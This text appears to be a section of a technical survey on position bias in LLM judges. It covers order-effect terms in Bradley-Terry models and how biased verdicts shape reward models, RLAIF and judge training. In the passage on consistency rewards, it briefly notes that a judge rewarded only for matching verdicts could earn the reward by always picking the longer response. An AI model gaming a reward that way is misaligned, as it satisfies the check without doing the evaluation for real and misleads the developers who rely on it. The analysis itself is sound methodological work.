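Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model turn win rates into scores without accounting for the slot, so biased win rates produce biased scores. Suppose X and Y are equally good and the judge picks the first slot 75% of the time. If X comes first in 80% of their comparisons, it wins 65% of them, and the Bradley-Terry model puts it ahead by 0.62 logits. Collecting more comparisons with the same 80/20 split makes this estimate look more certain but doesn't remove the bias.

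Lopsided schedules like this occur in practice. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, note that in the MT-Bench data, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes the advantage that a lopsided schedule gives some models, but leaves the compression described in the previous section. The alternative is to add a term for presentation order to the model used to score the verdicts.

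### The Davidson-Beaver model

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added a single parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. When item *i* comes first and item *j* second,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \beta)}}$$

The order term β is positive if the judge favours the first slot, and it has the same value for every pair. Statisticians use the same term to model home advantage in sport and White's advantage in chess. In a logistic regression, the term is the intercept, as *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes.

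The normal version adds a constant to Thurstone's Case V:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i - S_j + c}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This is the difference model with a biased criterion, so it allows a Type A effect but no Type B effect. Standard software fits both versions, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents one such package.

The logistic version is easy to fit by hand in a small case. Suppose a judge compares three responses and sees each pair in only one order.

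| First | Second | First response wins | Odds for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 60% | 1.5 |
| Y | Z | 80% | 4 |
| X | Z | 75% | 3 |

In the Davidson-Beaver model, the first slot multiplies the odds by a fixed number, $g = e^\beta$. Without this effect, the odds of X against Z would equal the odds of X against Y times the odds of Y against Z. The odds in the first two rows each include a factor of *g*, so their product, 6, is *g*² times the order-free odds of X against Z. The odds in the third row, 3, are *g* times the same order-free odds. Dividing 6 by 3 gives *g* = 2, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Halving the observed odds gives order-free odds of 0.75 for X against Y, 2 for Y against Z and 1.5 for X against Z.

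| | Plain Bradley-Terry | With the order term |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Z | −0.83 | −0.37 |
| β | none | 0.69 |

The plain model ranks X first because X always had the better slot. With the order term, Y ranks first, and its lead over Z falls from 1.13 to 0.69. The normal version gives the same ranking, with *c* at 0.59 and Y ahead of Z by 0.60.

With more data than parameters, no set of scores will match every percentage, so a computer has to find the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that, at the solution, the expected number of wins equals the actual number for each item and for the first slot. The hand-fitted solution meets these conditions because it reproduces all three percentages exactly.

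### What the term measures

The order term is the quality advantage that a response needs to offset the worse slot. In the example, Y is better than Z by 0.69 and the first slot is also worth 0.69, so if Z came first, each would win half the time. Swapping a pair changes the log-odds by twice the order term, because one response loses the better slot and the other gains it.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted order terms for fifteen judges that compared answers to factual questions in both orders. The term was −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, −0.84 for GPT-4o-mini, +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8. A term of +1.36 means that the judge picks the answer shown first in 80% of evenly matched pairs. Claude Opus 4.8's uncorrected verdicts were still enough to identify all five of the best answers among the 30 in the one set it judged. A strong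 order effect therefore need not distort the top of a ranking when the data include both orders and the answers differ clearly in quality.

The term also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's was +0.05 in this experiment, but its bias on the news summaries in the *BayesJudge* study is −4.70 in the same units. An order term from one benchmark therefore shouldn't be used to correct verdicts on another. If the first response always has the label A, the term also combines the judge's preference for the first position with its preference for the letter A.

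### When the data can separate quality from order

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating the order term. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between the two items in each comparison. Each closed loop in the graph has a total, found by adding 1 for each step from the response shown first to the one shown second and subtracting 1 for each step in the opposite direction. The data determine both the scores and the order term if the lines connect all the items and at least one loop has a nonzero total.

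The rule works because score differences cancel around a loop. Adding up the log-odds, with the sign reversed for backward steps, leaves only β times the total. If the total is zero, β cancels too, so the loop can't be used to estimate it.

A pair seen in both orders makes a two-step loop with a total of 2, so one such pair is enough if the lines connect all the items. Loops can also work when every pair appears in only one order. In the hand-fitted example, the steps from X to Y and from Y to Z each add 1, and the step from Z back to X subtracts 1, for a total of 1. Any triangle works, whatever the orders, because three steps of plus or minus 1 can't add up to zero.

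The condition fails in a design a developer could easily choose. Suppose two new models, A and B, each face two older models, C and D, and the new model's response always comes first. Every loop alternates between new and old models, so its total is zero. If A beats C in 73% of comparisons, the log-odds are 1. A might lead C by 1 with no order effect, or the two might be equal with an order term of 1. Raising both new models' scores by any amount and lowering β by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. More comparisons in this design therefore cannot distinguish between these explanations.

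The design still allows a fair comparison of A with B, because both had the first slot, but it can't show whether either is better than the older models. Comparing A with B directly, which would complete a triangle, or reversing one of the existing pairs would fix this in principle, but the estimate of β would then depend on a small part of the data.

A varied schedule also does not guarantee a precise estimate. Katoch and colleagues put the average order term on MT-Bench at −0.165, a slight lean towards the second slot, with a printed 95% interval from −0.253 to +0.076. That interval includes zero, although the paper treats the effect as confirmed. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because an upper limit of −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. The terms for different judges had a standard deviation of 0.337, about twice the average, so a single term for all of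 them would be badly wrong for many.

### Testing the term on 21 judges

Cai and colleagues give each judge its own order term, combine the judges' scores, and adjust the result with a small number of human comparisons. To test the method, they took 9,882 pairs of responses with human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. They ran 22 judges on every pair in both orders and dropped one that called a tie more than half the time, which left 410,164 judgments from 21 judges. The order terms differed widely in size and direction, and judges with larger terms generally had higher flip rates.

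The main test used the five judges that flipped most on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. The balanced condition kept the verdicts from both orders. The one-sided condition kept every verdict from one order but only 5% from the other. The last condition also added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time, whatever it contained. The researchers scored each method by how well it predicted held-out human verdicts.

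Pooling the verdicts while ignoring order and judge gave much worse predictions in the one-sided condition. Adding the artificial judges further worsened both the pooled scores and the results of the full method without order terms. The versions with order terms stayed stable on all three collections, which is good evidence that these terms protect against a lopsided schedule. However, the artificial judges are an easier test than they seem, because a fixed 90% preference for the first slot matches the model's assumptions exactly.

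Cai and colleagues fit the separate verdicts for each order, whereas some analysts combine the two orders first. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, computes one debiased probability for each pair before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. In the previous section's example, no set of scores could reproduce the averaged percentages. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens, barring a coincidence, whenever β is not zero and three items are all compared with each other. They concede that it may matter little in practice, because averaging mostly just rescales the scores when the differences in quality are small.

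### Judges that look insensitive

Shrinkage does more harm when an analyst uses the verdicts to decide which judges to trust. Some models multiply the quality difference by each judge's sensitivity, which measures how strongly the judge responds to that difference. Analysts may then give insensitive judges less weight or drop them.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model without an order term underestimates the sensitivity of a judge that leans toward one slot, even when the orders are balanced. For nearly even pairs, the estimated sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by 4*P*(1 − *P*), the same factor that shrinks small leads under averaging. If a judge picks the first slot on 90% of even pairs, the estimate is therefore only 36% of its true sensitivity.

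To test the formula, they estimated each judge's order term on 594 prompts and its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the term. Including the term raised the estimated sensitivity for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The formula predicted the size of the change closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

The order term can't recover sensitivity that the verdicts don't show. Liu and colleagues open with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments and ranked 17th of 18 judges without the term, and ask whether such a judge is unreliable or only biased. In their held-out test, its sensitivity was zero even with the order term included.

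The order term also changed a ranking. On MT-Bench, the model without it ranked claude-v1 first, while the model with it ranked GPT-4 first, as human voters did. Agreement with human voters is a more direct check on quality than the paper's other main result, that the term improved predictions of unseen verdicts by 14% to 23% on four datasets. Those verdicts were the judges' own and included their slot preferences, so better predictions show that the judges favor a slot, but not that the scores are closer to the truth.

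### Checking the fit

The plain models predict a pattern that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. An analyst can check this without fitting a model. The three-item example breaks the rule because Y beats Z 80% of the time but X beats Z only 75%. Order caused the violation here, but other causes could do the same in real data.

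Small violations are hard to tell from chance. The best plain Bradley-Terry scores for the example predict 56%, 76% and 79%, while the judge's figures were 60%, 80% and 75%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, a standard goodness-of-fit test gives *p* = 0.08, and an analyst might well accept the wrong ranking. With 400 of each, *p* falls below 0.001. The model with the order term can't fail this test, because it has three free parameters and only three percentages to match. Testing it would require data on more pairs, or on the same pairs in reverse order.

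*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a formal test of whether any set of scores could have produced the data. It treats "X against Y" and "Y against X" as separate contests, so an order effect counts as a departure from the model. When every pair has been compared, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the smallest departure the test can reliably detect. The test does not identify the cause of a misfit, so an analyst would still have to add an order term and see whether the misfit disappears.

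A model can fit a judge's verdicts perfectly without showing why the judge favors one slot. The first section gave two explanations for a judge that picked X 90% of the time when X came first and 50% when it came second. X's true lead was 1.10 under one explanation and 1.61 under the other. The Davidson-Beaver model fits both percentages exactly, but it gives a lead of 1.10 only because it assumes that a slot preference shifts the log-odds by a constant.

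### When the lean varies

A constant term is wrong if the judge's order bias varies from pair to pair. Patching and colleagues tested the Davidson-Beaver model on people who compared the brightness of two spots. With 3.2 seconds between the spots, the average log-odds for the first spot fell steadily from +0.11 for the dimmest pairs to −0.27 for the brightest, a change of direction that no single constant can describe. Their regression test gave only suggestive evidence against a constant at this gap (*p* = 0.056), but a direct comparison of the two weights gave much clearer evidence (*p* = 0.001).

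In chess, too, the order effect can depend on strength. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) studied US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019 and built a model in which the advantage of moving first can grow with the players' strength. He says that analysts rarely use the usual models for order and ties because those models fit real data poorly.

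Some variation in the lean does little harm. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose lean varied at random from pair to pair, then fitted a constant order term. They measured agreement with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. As the standard deviation of the lean rose from 0 to 1, τ fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 and stayed higher than it was without an order term. But the variation was unrelated to quality, so much of it averaged out. A lean that grows with the quality of the responses would distort the scores systematically, and the brightness data show that kind of lean.

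Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible model, in which each item has one score for the first slot and another for the second. A sports team would have separate strengths at home and away. This happens to suit a judge that weights the slots unequally. Suppose the first slot has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1, and three responses have qualities of 0, 5 and 10. Their scores are then

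- in the first slot: 0, 4 and 8
- in the second slot: 0, 5 and 10

With a constant order term, the two sets would differ by the same amount for every response. Here the gap widens with quality, and the ratio of the two spreads, 0.8, is the ratio of the weights. An analyst could therefore look for unequal weights without the outside quality ratings that the shared-quality test requires. Fitting both sets takes nearly twice as many parameters, so each response has to appear often in both slots.

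### Verdicts that never vary

The model may have no finite solution when the judge is deterministic. If X beats Y every time in both orders, a larger lead for X always makes the data more probable, so the estimated lead grows without limit. Without an order term, finite scores exist only if the items can't be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. With an order term, there is also no finite solution if the judge always picks the same position. The order term goes to infinity, and any set of scores fits equally well.

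Using many questions usually prevents this, because each model then wins some comparisons and loses others. It would not help in the previous section's example of a benchmark judged at temperature zero, where only model X ever led by enough to overcome the judge's lean toward the first answer. X wins all 100 questions when it comes first and 40 when it comes second. The Davidson-Beaver model then gives X an infinite lead, even though Y has the better answer on most questions. This happens because the order term assumes that chance decides close calls, while this judge's verdicts are deterministic.

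Butler and Whelan give a procedure for finding the comparisons that cause infinite estimates. Analysts can get finite scores by adding a penalty for large values, as *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* does, or by using the bias-reduced estimates available in standard software. With a complete position lock, though, the penalty alone would determine the scores and would make all the responses equal, as counting every flip as a tie does.

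### Biases that travel with the response

Judges also have biases that no swap can reveal. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it preferred the more elaborate version every time. An obvious remedy is to add a term for elaborateness alongside the order term. If response *a* comes first and response *b* second, the log-odds for *a* are then

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \beta$$

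where *x* is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the judge's bias towards elaborateness.

Xu and colleagues show that comparisons can determine β but not *c*. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting δ from *c* leaves the log-odds of every verdict unchanged. The two changes cancel when an elaborate response is compared with a terse one, and neither affects the log-odds when both responses are elaborate or both are terse. The new values therefore fit any set of verdicts exactly as well as the old ones. If a judge prefers an elaborate response to a terse one by 1 in log-odds, the elaborate response might be better by 1 with no bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2.

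The order term does not have this problem because the same response can appear in either slot. But an elaborate response is elaborate in every comparison, just as the new models in the faulty design were always first. The proof applies to any fixed feature of a response, such as its formatting.

More data does not help estimate *c*. Xu and colleagues built 48 sets of answers with four judges, moved *c* by up to one unit from its estimate, and readjusted everything else. The fit did not worsen to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

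Their remedy, paired rendering, is to write a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and give both one shared quality score. When a judge compares two versions of the same answer, quality cancels. The log-odds for the first slot are then β + *c* if the elaborate version comes first and β − *c* if the terse one does. If those figures are 1.5 and −0.5, β is 0.5 and *c* is 1. With this design, moving *c* did worsen the fit, lowering the log-likelihood by 10.8 with 8 answers and by 172.7 with 40.

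Paired rendering assumes that elaboration adds nothing of value. That was true of these answers because the extra clauses were empty by design. In ordinary responses, a longer explanation may well be more useful, and the shared score would count the judge's legitimate preference for it as bias. The developer must also be able to rewrite the responses without changing their content.

The problem is milder when the items are models instead of single responses. A model's answers vary in length from question to question, so a length term like those in *OSCAR* and in the work of Katoch and colleagues can be estimated. The term may not measure only bias, though, since longer answers may be better. A judge's preference for its own family of models is harder to isolate. If GPT-4 is the only judge, pairwise verdicts can't show whether it favours OpenAI's models or those models are better, because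 a model's developer is the same on every question.

Without paired rendering, an analyst can still estimate *c* by assuming that quality is unrelated to elaborateness. How well this works depends on whether the assumption is true. The assumption was true by construction in Xu and colleagues' factual test, and correcting Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts raised the share of the five best answers the model found from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, human raters tended to prefer the longer summaries, and the same kind of correction, applied to length, lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

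The factual test also included the standard remedy for order effects, which is to run both orders and take a majority vote. With this remedy, the five judges with a strong bias towards elaboration found 61% of the best answers on average, the same as with no correction. A term for elaborateness raised that to 85%. These judges were wrong mainly because they preferred elaborate answers, and removing the order effect didn't change that preference.

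A few trusted verdicts can show whether a correction for elaborateness is safe to use. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected scores agreed with a sample of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials for each sample size. Helpful corrections passed only 34% of the time with 10 comparisons and 59% with 40.

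## What order effects do to reward models and RLAIF

Developers usually fit a reward model to a judge's verdicts with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for response *y* to prompt *x* as the score. Since the model scores each response separately, the order in which two responses are presented can't affect their scores. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges for twelve biases and marked position as not applicable for the seven that were reward models of this kind.

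The judge's order effect still reaches the rewards through the labels. What it does there depends on how the developer assigned the slots.

### From verdict to reward

If the order was random, the slot helped each response about as often as it hurt it. The reward model still learns which response is better, though from noisier labels, but the reward gaps it learns are too small. With a constant lean of 2 in log-odds toward one slot, a true lead of 1 becomes a gap of 0.45, as in the earlier example of averaged percentages. Collecting more labels reduces the noise, but the gaps stay too small.

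Smaller gaps matter because reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, maximised

$$(1-\lambda)\,r - \lambda D$$

where *D* measures how far the model has moved and λ was 0.05. Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the best attainable model as doubling the penalty relative to the reward. A developer can undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering λ. But if the judge leans more on some tasks than on others, the gaps shrink by different factors, and no single λ corrects them all.

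A worse problem arises when order correlates with another property of the responses. Suppose a developer compares equally good responses from a newer and an older model, and a script always puts the newer model's response first. If the judge leans towards the first response by 1 in log-odds, the newer model wins 73% of the comparisons. The reward model can reproduce that figure only by giving the newer model's responses a reward 1 higher. If the newer model's response came first in 80% of pairs, it would win 64% of them and the reward difference would be 0.57. With random order, it would win half and there would be no reward difference.

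The reward model isn't told which model wrote a response, but it can use anything in the text that distinguishes the two models. If the newer model uses more headings, the reward model will reward headings, and reinforcement learning will produce more of them. Pan and colleagues point out that the responses of a policy (the model in training) move steadily further from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A false preference learned from responses with three headings could lead it to reward responses with ten.

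*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats errors in human labels as random noise with an average of zero, and errors in AI labels as a fixed bias that depends on the input and doesn't average out with more data. An order effect acts mostly like noise if the responses are shown in random order, but becomes a fixed bias if one kind of response always comes first. The survey also overstates the difference between human and AI labels, since human comparisons have order effects too.

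Once the false preference is in the reward model, swapping the responses can't reveal it, because the reward model gives each response the same score in any order. To find it, the developer would have to go back to the labels, with a record of the order in which the judge saw the responses, or test the reward model on responses that differ only in their headings.

### How early RLAIF handled order

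Bai and colleagues introduced RLAIF in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model also revises its own answers. According to Lee and colleagues, Bai's team trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences and did not compare the two directly.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The models that labeled the preferences came from Google's PaLM 2 family. For each pair of summaries, the labeler reasoned about their quality and then answered "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, ran the prompt again with the summaries swapped, and averaged the two results.

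They also measured how often each labeler favoured the same slot in both orders. The first-slot share in this table is calculated from their figures.

| Labeler | Same slot twice | Slot favoured in those cases | First-slot share | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | first, 94% of the time | 58% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | second, 91% of the time | 41% | 73.8% |
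| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | second, 99% of the time | 23% | 62.7% |

The large and small labelers favored opposite positions, so a developer who replaced the large one with the cheaper small one would have reversed the bias. The last column gives agreement after averaging, and the smallest labeler's low agreement there suggests that averaging did not make up for its weaknesses. Lee and colleagues think its stronger order effect may be partly responsible, along with its lower general ability.

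Judging each pair in both orders doubled the cost of AI labeling, but the researchers estimated that it would still be only $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. *HRLAIF* (2024), a later variant of RLAIF, also included a step to counter position bias in its basic labeling procedure.

### Soft labels, hard labels and dropped pairs

A hard label names a winner. A soft label gives each response a share, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on these. If *p* is response X's share, the training loss for the pair is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds of *p*:

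$$r(x, X) - r(x, Y) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier example, with a lean of 2 and a true lead of 1, X wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, so the judge's most likely verdict changes with the order. The developer can turn this pair into a training example in several ways.

| Treatment of the pair | Label for X | Reward gap it pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label from averaged probabilities | 0.61 | 0.45 |
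| Soft label from averaged log-odds | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Hard label for the response with the higher average | 1 | no limit |
| Tie, because the verdict flipped | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dropped, because the verdict flipped | none | none |

Averaging the log-odds gives the right gap here because the lean is constant. A hard label turns a 61% preference into a certainty, so it has the same effect on the reward model as a 99% preference. That pushes the gap wider, although in practice other pairs limit how far it can grow. If each pair is instead judged once, in random order, Y also wins some of the comparisons. Over many similar pairs, the resulting hard labels push the gap towards the same 0.45 as the averaged soft label, but with more noise.

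Soft labels preserve less information when the judge reasons before answering, because it then puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If swapping the order flips its choice, the two probabilities average to about 0.5, which is nearly the same as a tie. If this happened with PaLM 2 XS, more than half its labels carried almost no information about which summary was better.

Labeling a pair a tie trains the reward model to give both responses the same reward, whereas dropping the pair lets the rest of the training data determine the difference in reward. If the judge is position-locked on pairs with real differences, tie labels teach the reward model to ignore those differences.

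Dropping flipped pairs also changes the mix of qualities the training labels cover. In Zarei and colleagues' study, for example, judges gave different verdicts in the two orders on a median of 43% of comparisons for informativeness but only 4% for fluency. Dropping those comparisons would keep nearly all the fluency labels but little more than half the informativeness labels. The reward model would then be trained on more labels about how a summary reads than about what it contains.

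### Judges that compare pairs during reinforcement learning

Some developers skip the reward model and use a judge during training. Suppose the judge compares each new response with a fixed reference answer, and the policy receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and converts each reward $r_j$ into an advantage:

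$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If every response in the group receives the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

With a deterministic judge that favours the first slot by 2, the reward depends on where the policy's response goes. In the first slot, a response wins unless it is more than 2 worse than the reference. A policy whose responses are all 1 worse than the reference would receive full reward every time, so the reward would provide no signal for improving it. In the second slot, a response wins only if it is more than 2 better, so an average policy might never receive a reward.

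Running both orders and averaging gives half a point to every response within 2 of the reference in quality, whether better or worse. The reward therefore provides no guidance on close comparisons, which may be most of them. A noisier judge would restore some of the signal by making the reward change more gradually with quality.

The judge could instead compare the sampled responses with each other. They all come from the same policy, so a response's place in the list is unrelated to its content. Always showing earlier samples first would then add noise to the rewards without teaching a false preference.

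### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also try to train the order effect out of the judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. They built 22,000 training pairs so that the better response in each was known. The worse response either reached a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or answered a corrupted version of an ordinary request.

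The basic reward was 1 for a correct verdict. A stricter version, the consistency reward, gave 1 only if the judge was correct in both orders. Requiring correctness matters because a judge rewarded only for giving the same verdict in both orders could earn the reward by always choosing the longer response.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judge's results on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers.

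| Training | Accuracy in each order | Correct in both orders | Verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by about four points and cut the flip rate from 44% to 37%. Showing each pair in both orders instead of one made almost no difference to the flip rate. The consistency reward cut the flip rate by another eight points but barely changed accuracy.

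The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by about five points, but the accuracies imply that the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from about 22% to 27%. The judge had stopped deciding these additional pairs by position, but it was wrong on them about as often as right, so the increase in correct pairs doesn't show better judgment. Among pairs with the same verdict in both orders, the share it got right fell from about 65% to 62%.

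Replacing flipped pairs with consistent errors may not improve RLAIF. A flipped pair gets a neutral label if the developer averages the two orders, and the flip is evidence that the judge is unreliable on that pair. A consistent error adds a false preference to the training set, and comparing the orders doesn't reveal it. The flip rate is also a less useful check on a judge that has been rewarded for lowering it.

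On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the consistency reward reversed the accuracy gap between the two orders without shrinking it. The judge scored 63.1% in the first order and 51.4% in the second without the reward, and 52.3% and 64.6% with it.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately from 0 to 10. Its verdict cannot flip when the order changes, though it can give both responses the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and tied 9.4%, while the best pairwise judge of that size got 43.9% right in both orders. But if ties and flips both count as half right, the separate-scoring judge gets 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge is slightly ahead, at about 73% to 72%. Most of the apparent advantage of separate scoring on this test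 therefore comes from the strict scoring rule, which gives a pairwise judge no credit for a flipped pair.

### Other consistency training

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three stages. The judge first learned to follow a scoring guide, then to prefer unbiased verdicts over biased ones on examples that varied the order, length and format of the answers. In the last stage, it earned rewards for pairwise verdicts that matched reference scores for the two answers.

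The judge's pairwise verdicts agreed with its own separate scores in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the model Yang and colleagues started from. Separate scores do not depend on order, so perfect agreement would rule out an order effect, but at 65.5% the effect could still be large. Yang and colleagues report no flip rate, so the results do not show how much the order effect changed.

Agreement with human annotators on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8% with all three stages. Without the stage aimed at bias it was 75.7%, so that stage added about one percentage point, and only part of the stage concerned order. Its preferred verdicts also came from a stronger judge, which could pass on any order effect of its own.

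Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse response had a misleading advantage, such as extra length, a confident tone or being placed first. They measured sensitivity as the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when they introduced a bias. Adding these pairs reduced a 7-billion-parameter judge's sensitivity from 20.7% to 10.8%, with the same training procedure. Those figures pool all twelve biases, so the improvement on order could be larger or smaller.

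Their position test can also miss an order effect. It starts with pairs that the judge gets right when the better response is first, then swaps the order. An error after the swap means the judge picked the first slot both times. If a judge picks the second slot both times, its original verdict was wrong, so the test excludes the pair. Training that pushed a judge towards the second slot would therefore appear to remove the order effect.

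The pooled results show signs of overcorrection. The trained judge was right on 77.4% of pairs with a bias introduced, compared with 72.1% of the original pairs. A judge that ignored the misleading features should do about equally well on both. In training, the response with the misleading feature was always the worse one, so the judge probably learned to count the feature against a response.

General ability did not improve either. On four other benchmarks, the judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than one trained without the added pairs. These benchmarks counted a verdict only if it was correct in both orders, so the scores should have risen if the training had reduced flips on ordinary pairs without making the judge less able.

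### Effects on the trained policy

The most important question is whether the order effect changes the trained model. Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained summarization policies with rewards from different labelers, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the starting model's. The last column gives the estimated win rate if the summaries had been equally long.

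| Source of the reward | Preferred to the starting model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels | 71% | 59% |
| Reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS scoring each summary directly | 74% | 65% |

PaLM 2 XS favoured the same slot on 56% of pairs, yet its labels produced a policy about as good as PaLM 2 L's. The three-point difference could be chance (*p* = 0.07) and disappears after the adjustment for length. A labeler with a strong order effect can evidently still be useful if the developer averages both orders. But every reward model in the table that learned from pairs used averaged labels, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without the correction. The labelers differed in ability as well as in their order effects.

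Direct scoring used the same small labeler but had it score each response on its own, which removed the slots. People preferred the policy trained on these scores to the one trained on the labeler's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues credit the direct use of the labeler's judgments and scores that don't go out of date as the policy changes, as a reward model does. Removing the slots could also have helped, but the experiment changed all of these things at once, so their effects can't be separated.

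Small differences between labels may matter a good deal. In another test, labels from two prompts agreed with human preferences 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the policy from the better prompt 59% of the time, even though its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). This could be a fluke, since there were only two policies, but it suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the policy itself.

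A direct test would use the same judge and response pairs throughout and change only how order is handled. The developer would train one reward model on verdicts from a fixed order, another on verdicts from random order, and others on verdicts averaged over both orders or on pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped. They would then train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the policies' responses. In the fixed-order condition, the first response could always have a feature that doesn't affect its quality, such as bullet points. Any extra bullet points in that policy's responses, compared with the random-order policy's, would show how much of the judge's order bias had reached the trained model.
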